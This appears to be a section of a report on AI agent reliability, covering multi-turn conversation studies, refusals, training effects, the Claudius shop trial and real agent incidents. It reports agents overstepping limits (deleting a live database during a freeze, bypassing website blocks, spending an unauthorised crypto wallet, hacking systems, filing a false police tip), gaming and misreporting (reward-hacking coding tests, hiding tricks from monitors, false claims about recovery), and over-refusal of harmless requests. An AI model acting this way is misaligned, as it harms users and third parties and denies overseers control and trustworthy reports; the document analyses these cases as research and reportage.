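Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction arrived over several messages. They fell by only about 5% when the pieces of the instruction arrived together in one list, so rewording explains little of the loss.

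Laban and colleagues split this loss into a drop in ability and a rise in unreliability. They measured ability by how well a model did in the best tenth of its runs on a task, and unreliability by the gap between the best tenth and the worst. When the instruction came in pieces, ability fell by 15% and unreliability more than doubled, to an average gap of about 50 points out of 100.

The models tended to propose a full solution too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and to keep building on it after the user had contradicted it. Their answers also grew longer. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote answers about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

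The loss would probably be larger in unattended work. Laban and colleagues gave a conversation full marks if any of the model's attempts was right, even if earlier ones were wrong. A refund agent might already have sent the money on a wrong first attempt. There may also be nobody to supply the missing detail, so the wrong assumption would go uncorrected.

*Wrong with Confidence* gives an idea of how often assumptions go wrong. Its models answered 471 questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as whom the question was about, and 52% of these answers were wrong. The models stated their assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 cases (6%). If an agent made errors at the same rate on unclear refund requests and handled all the others perfectly, it would get 5.2% of requests wrong when one in ten was unclear, for a reliability of 1.3 nines. Even if only one in 100 was unclear,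 the agent couldn't get beyond 2.3 nines without learning to ask or to pass the case on.

A company can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent complete instructions at the start. Laban and colleagues found that even splitting an instruction into two messages made models less reliable. Repeating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it received the original instruction in one message. But an agent also collects information as it works. It might read the booking before the fare rules, and if it decides on the amount after reading only the booking, complete instructions won't help.

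### Later tests of the same effect

Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older models on 48 mathematics problems to measure how much of the harm from conversation history comes from the model's own replies. Each model saw the whole conversation in one condition and only the user's messages in the other. When its earlier replies were included, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 90% to 69%, Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%, and Llama-4 Scout's from 96% to 85%, although that last difference could be due to chance.

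When its context included its own earlier replies, Mistral-7B tended to keep responding that more information was needed, even after it had all of it. This is the opposite of answering too early. An agent that did this while handling a refund would wait for a reply that never comes, though a stalled refund is easier to notice than a wrong one.

The effect is smaller in some kinds of work. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined question-answering systems, mostly ones that look up documents. When the system looked nothing up, spreading a question over several messages lowered the score by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with sending the same pieces together. When it did look up documents, searching again at each message partly offset the loss from rewording the question.

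Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misread what the user means. It proposes a second model that uses what it has learned from past conversations to rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction. This reduced the drop in performance for several models. Such a system may interpret a vague request better, but it still lacks any details that nobody has given it.

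Further training helps too. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models' performance fell by at least 31% when they received mathematics problems in pieces. Extra training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, but it made the smallest model somewhat worse at complete instructions. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded a model both for right answers and for abstaining while it lacked information. After training, the model kept 75.1% of its single-message performance in long conversations, up from 62.6%, and abstained in 73.4% of the cases where it should have, up from 33.5%.

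These results make it harder to blame conversational training, because the remedy was more training in conversation. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference that named Laban's paper one of its best of the year, also pointed to a gap between the data developers train models on and the way people use them. The models may have been trained too little on long conversations.

### Chatty output, refusals and skipped instructions

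An assistant might begin its answer with "Sure, here are the invoice details", which is harmless in a chat but can crash a program that expects only data. Constrained output has largely solved this problem. The developer supplies a template that lists the fields and the type of value each allows. As the model writes, the software blocks every token that would break the template. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that an older GPT-4 model followed complex templates less than 40% of the time. Training raised this to 93% in a newer model, and blocking invalid tokens raised it to 100% on the company's test.

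A reply in a valid format can still have the wrong content. If the template requires an order number and the invoice has none, the model may have to invent one, so a good template includes a way to mark a value as missing. Meyerson and colleagues also found that malformed replies were often a sign of faulty reasoning, so software that forces every reply into the right format may hide a useful warning.

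Assistants also refuse some harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Such refusals have become less common, but in unattended work even a few can cause trouble if nobody planned for them. In January 2024 shoppers on Amazon found products with names like "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request". Sellers had evidently used a language model to write the names and published them without reading them. This failure is easy to catch if software flags refusals separately.

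Templates do much less to prevent skipped instructions. In 2025 Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. When given all 500, the best model followed 68% of the instructions, and most of the failures were omissions. A template can require a refund agent to fill in a field for the identity check, but the agent can write "passed" without doing the check. It is safer for ordinary code to block the refund until its own record shows that the check took place.

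### Separating conversational training from other causes

Any language model is somewhat unreliable because it picks each token at random from the likely ones, and a run can go wrong by chance. Laban and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of the randomness. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, the gap between its best and worst runs fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. When it received the instruction in pieces, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's gap didn't shrink at all. A gap of about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Random token choice therefore explains much of the variation on complete instructions but little of the extra variation in conversations.

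Long inputs also cause errors. In Şenol's second experiment, three older models kept track of a changing record, such as a budget or the stock in a warehouse, over 100 messages, with questions that stayed equally hard throughout. When the models had the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 messages. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the record, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The models' answers to a repeated question stayed fairly consistent even as they became wrong, so asking several times gave little warning of errors. The decline resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, and nothing in the experiment ties it to conversational training.

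To test whether conversational training is the cause, an experiment has to vary the training. Laban and Şenol didn't do this. Ibrahim and colleagues did, but they started from assistants. The most informative comparison that follows one model through the stages is an old one. In 2022 OpenAI published results for GPT-3 as a base model, after training on example answers, and after further preference training that turned it into InstructGPT:

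| Measure | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up details (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Score on a test of common misconceptions (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |

The finished assistant did better than the base model on both measures. Preference training improved the score on misconceptions, nearly doubling it, but it also doubled the rate of made-up details in tasks where the answer should have come only from the text provided. Blaming "assistant training" as a whole is therefore too broad, since one stage of it can undo part of the gain from another. An invoice agent depends mainly on not making up details, the measure that preference training made worse. Developers have changed their methods a great deal since 2022, so we can't infer from these figures what preference training does to a current model.

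A company also couldn't avoid the problem by using a base model, which only continues the text it receives. The training that produces chatty replies also teaches a model to follow instructions, which an agent needs to do at every step. In practice, the company has to choose between different kinds of later training.

Training on checkable tasks is an alternative to training on human ratings, and models that had it did far better on the long sums that Sinha and colleagues set. The tests compared different models, so they don't isolate the effect of this training. But they suggest that models can overcome much of their weakness on long tasks and still be assistants.

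Like human raters, who can reward a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, a program that grades answers can be fooled if its tests miss the fault. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned during training to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, which the grader counted as success. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it often kept using them without mentioning them. Faults that tests miss are particularly dangerous in unattended work if the company checks the agent's results with similar tests.

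None of these comparisons measured reliability at several nines. The researchers counted errors in single answers or conversations, where failure rates ranged from a few percent to more than 90%. They didn't run the same agent, with and without preference training, through thousands of long tasks. An effect of preference training that is clear at an error rate of 20% might disappear at 0.1%, where the remaining mistakes may have different causes, or it might account for most of those mistakes.

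## Incidents, field trials and surveys from real use

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The trial tested how a model performs over weeks of work when real customers make requests that no test designer planned.

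### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, and it had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web for products, set prices, keep notes and ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves. It talked to its customers, Anthropic's employees, through the company's chat system.

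The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It gave discount codes to people who talked it into them, and gave some items away. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online.

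Corrections to Claudius's behavior didn't last. When an employee questioned giving staff 25% off if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

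Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests such as discounts, but thought many of the mistakes very likely happened because it needed better instructions and business tools. The failures suggest more than one cause. Excessive willingness to grant requests could explain the discounts and the free cubes, but not the failure to order the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and earned as much as $85. It also doesn't explain the invented payment account.

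### What improved the shop

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius also got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed each item's cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

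One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer who asked for it. Prices went up and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, which acted as Claudius's manager, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the full price of an item. The manager approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it denied. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

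By the end of the second phase, Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. It said the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This fits the experiments in which warmer models made more errors and agreed more with users. But the trial couldn't test this explanation, because no shopkeeper without that training ran the same shop. The model, tools and instructions also changed during the trial, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals.

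Anthropic didn't train a special shopkeeping model for the second phase, so the improvement came from general-purpose models with better tools and instructions. Even if training for helpfulness caused many of the early losses, a company may not have to undo that training to run a better shop.

Customers could still cause trouble deliberately. Claudius and its manager were ready to fix the price of a large onion delivery in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at a wage below California's legal minimum. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also quickly manipulated a shop that the agent ran in their newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

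The trial was never fully unattended, because Claudius had to go through a person to make purchases and employees stepped in when it got into difficulty. The results are hard to turn into a success rate, because a shop's work doesn't divide neatly into runs that pass or fail. Many of the customers were also trying to make Claudius fail. A shop open to the public would probably attract fewer such people, but they would keep any money or goods they got out of it.

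Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes stores and cafés where a lead agent makes the decisions, other agents handle purchasing and customer messages, and people do the physical work. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from the company's blog, that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The San Francisco store's agent bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The egg and tomato orders are hard to explain as attempts to please a customer, because no customer had asked for them. They were easy to notice,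 and the baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

### Agents that kept going

Other agents have done more serious damage by continuing when they should have stopped. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run programs from requests in plain English. He had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

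Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent himself. The agent wrote that it had panicked after a query came back empty, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and to add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Until then, only an instruction had protected the live data. The separation moved that protection into software, so it no longer depended on the model following instructions.

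Anthropic's agents took unwanted actions on real websites during testing and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a flaw in its software
- submitting sensitive forms
- getting around restrictions on data
- getting around limits in the agent's own web tool

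Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the vague task of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

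If a fault in the invoice process spoiled one invoice in 1,000 and nobody noticed for 81 days, the company would have 810 wrong invoices to find and correct.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't seem to fit, because the agent did what its instructions asked and nothing blocked it. It failed to recognise that this form, unlike most forms on randomly chosen pages, could mislead a murder investigation, and its instructions apparently didn't limit it to harmless pages.

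Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access prevents these failures during tests, but a company whose agent needs the web to do its job can't do the same.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October.

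In one case, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The website had blocked the agent's first request, but the agent found a way around this. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model grading the task marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect instead of consistently flagging the behaviour.

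In another case, on 26 June, an agent needed money to complete a test task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. In its reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Both agents wrote down a good reason to stop and then carried on. A company might catch some failures like these by monitoring an agent's reasoning for doubts about permission and pausing the run when they appear. This only works if the reasoning mentions the problem, and training can teach a model to leave it out.

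OpenAI responded by tightening security, blocking access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and improving how it grades behaviour. It also extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. The October case shows one difficulty with automatic grading, since the model that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings was itself a grader.

OpenAI's agents showed related behaviour in July, when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested that training was the cause. When a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, he argues, "it pays out anyway", which makes cheating more likely next time. If he is right, the problem comes from training on tasks that a program grades, not from training on what people like to read.

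The shop and these incidents therefore suggest different causes. Claudius gave in too easily to people's requests, while the agents in the incidents continued with a task after a website or a missing permission should have stopped them. Both failures could be called "too helpful", since both put completing a request ahead of other considerations, but training a model to be less agreeable in conversation might do nothing about an agent that has learned to finish a task regardless of the consequences. No developer has published a comparison of the same agent with and without each kind of training in situations like these.

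### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Nineteen cases are weak evidence of how reliable OpenAI's agents are, because the company hasn't said how many runs they came from. The agents avoided such incidents with 2.7 nines of reliability if there were 10,000 runs, and 4.7 if there were a million. The count can also rise while the agents are improving, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

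Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn mostly from public reports, says there may be much more severe cases that companies didn't report or didn't catch. It grades each case by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it. Such a catalogue is useful for deciding which checks to build, but it can't show how often each check will be needed.

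Anthropic has published a few counts along with the number of runs or transcripts (records of what a model did) it examined. Some of these counts concern four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

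According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of these four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth turned up in August among transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

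The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

Counting each incident as a failure and everything else as a success gives very different results:

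| What Anthropic counted | Incidents | Share | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the UK institute's test | 9 of 43 | 21% | 0.7 |
| Transcripts in the first search | 3 of 141,000 | 0.002% | 4.7 |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 4 of 9.2 million | 0.00004% | 6.4 |
| Transcripts in the widest scan | 4 of 481 million | 0.0000008% | 8.1 |

None of these figures measures Claude's reliability. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude probably couldn't have caused such an incident in them. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The counts also exclude ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sum.

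The 43 runs come closest to a repeated test of one kind of task. If they were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 11% and 35%. But they come from one model in a hacking exercise without its usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave while processing invoices. To estimate that, a company has to count the times its own agent could have caused harm, then examine enough of them to find unreported harm.

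### What companies and users report

Companies that use agents have mostly limited how much the agents do without human intervention. In December 2025 Melissa Pan and colleagues published *Measuring Agents in Production*, which combined a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of cases, the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents' work.

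A limit of ten steps makes sense because errors multiply, and a check after every ten steps also stops a mistake from spreading into later steps. The survey can't show that companies chose short runs for these reasons, since some jobs don't need more than ten steps. It also predates the current models, which can work for much longer.

Companies have become more cautious about letting AI agents act without human review, according to surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In July 2026, 75% of the firms surveyed either allowed agents to change live systems without review or planned to, and in August the share was 56%. If each survey had sampled 100 firms at random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points, so a 19-point drop would probably be real. But firms that answer a news site's survey are unlikely to be a random sample, and the mix of firms could have been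 different in August.

The fall came just after several widely reported incidents, including the Hugging Face hack in July. These incidents may have frightened some managers, but we can't establish the reason from two surveys a month apart. The question also grouped firms that already allowed unreviewed changes with firms that only planned to. If most of the fall came from abandoned plans, practice may have changed little. Even in August, more than half of the firms were willing to let agents make unreviewed changes.

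In a 2026 study, Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI, and unreliability was the most common concern. This is some evidence that mistakes matter to people in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. People can only report errors they notice, so surveys tend to miss silent failures. How much someone worries may also depend more on one memorable mistake than on how many errors they have encountered.

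### Why coding agents spread anyway

Programmers widely adopted coding agents while those agents were still far from three nines. Tests and reviewers check most of the agents' code before it reaches users, so this adoption doesn't refute the claim that unattended automated work needs many nines.

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes and gets 80% of them right, so 200 are wrong. If automatic tests catch 80% of the wrong changes, 40 are left, and if a reviewer catches three-quarters of those, ten get through. The team accepts 810 changes, of which 98.8% are right. Testing and review have raised reliability from 0.7 nines for the agent's changes to 1.9 for the code the team accepts.

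The 190 rejected changes use some of the team's time and computing power but don't harm customers. Even the ten that get through are often easy to undo, because programmers keep every earlier version of their code. Refunds are rarely as easy to check or undo. An airline can't run a set of tests to check whether a passenger deserved the money, and the passenger may not give it back.

In October 2026 Google reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Agents handled the other 12% or so without that help, but the figure doesn't show how many of those changes a person reviewed afterwards. The 88% is not an error rate, because a programmer may steer an agent when the original request was incomplete or when someone had to choose between two good designs.

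Replit's agent was also a coding agent, and it did serious damage because it could act directly on a live database. If Lemkin had been able to review the command first, he could have rejected it. A model that is reliable enough to write code for review can therefore still be far too unreliable to run commands on live data.

The same arrangement can work for other tasks where checking takes little effort and mistakes are reversible. An invoice agent could prepare payments for the end of the day, and ordinary code could compare each one with the order and the supplier's known bank account. The company would still need a person to handle invoices that don't match. It would also need to keep the checks even if they seldom find anything, because people who monitor a reliable system tend to miss the few failures that remain.

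Many successful coding agents run on assistant-style models, so conversational training doesn't prevent a model from doing valuable work over many steps. It could still make the model less reliable than it would otherwise be. A team that catches most errors in testing might never notice the difference, but a company that had removed its reviewers would be harmed by every additional mistake.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

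A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 reduces physician review in stages. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Approval in advance can prevent harm while nobody knows how well the system works on real patients. Review afterwards can't prevent the first harm from a wrong prescription, but it still measures the error rate and lets the physician contact the patient. The weekly sample mainly detects changes, such as a new version of the model that performs worse.

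The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limits the damage a wrong choice can do, so the system needs fewer nines. It also leaves fewer ways for the system to go wrong.

A small weekly sample would be slow to reveal a problem. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate had risen to 1%, the chance of seeing an error in any one week would be only 18%. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A sudden jump to a 20% error rate would almost certainly show up in the first week's sample.

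The first 500 cases can't establish a high level of reliability either. By the rule of three, 500 cases without an error would show only that the system probably makes errors on fewer than about 0.6% of prescriptions, which is 2.2 nines. Even that holds only if the physicians caught every mistake and later patients resemble the first 500. To claim three nines, the company would need 3,000 cases without an error. At 20 checks a week, the remaining 2,500 would take 125 weeks, and Nolla would probably have replaced the model by then.
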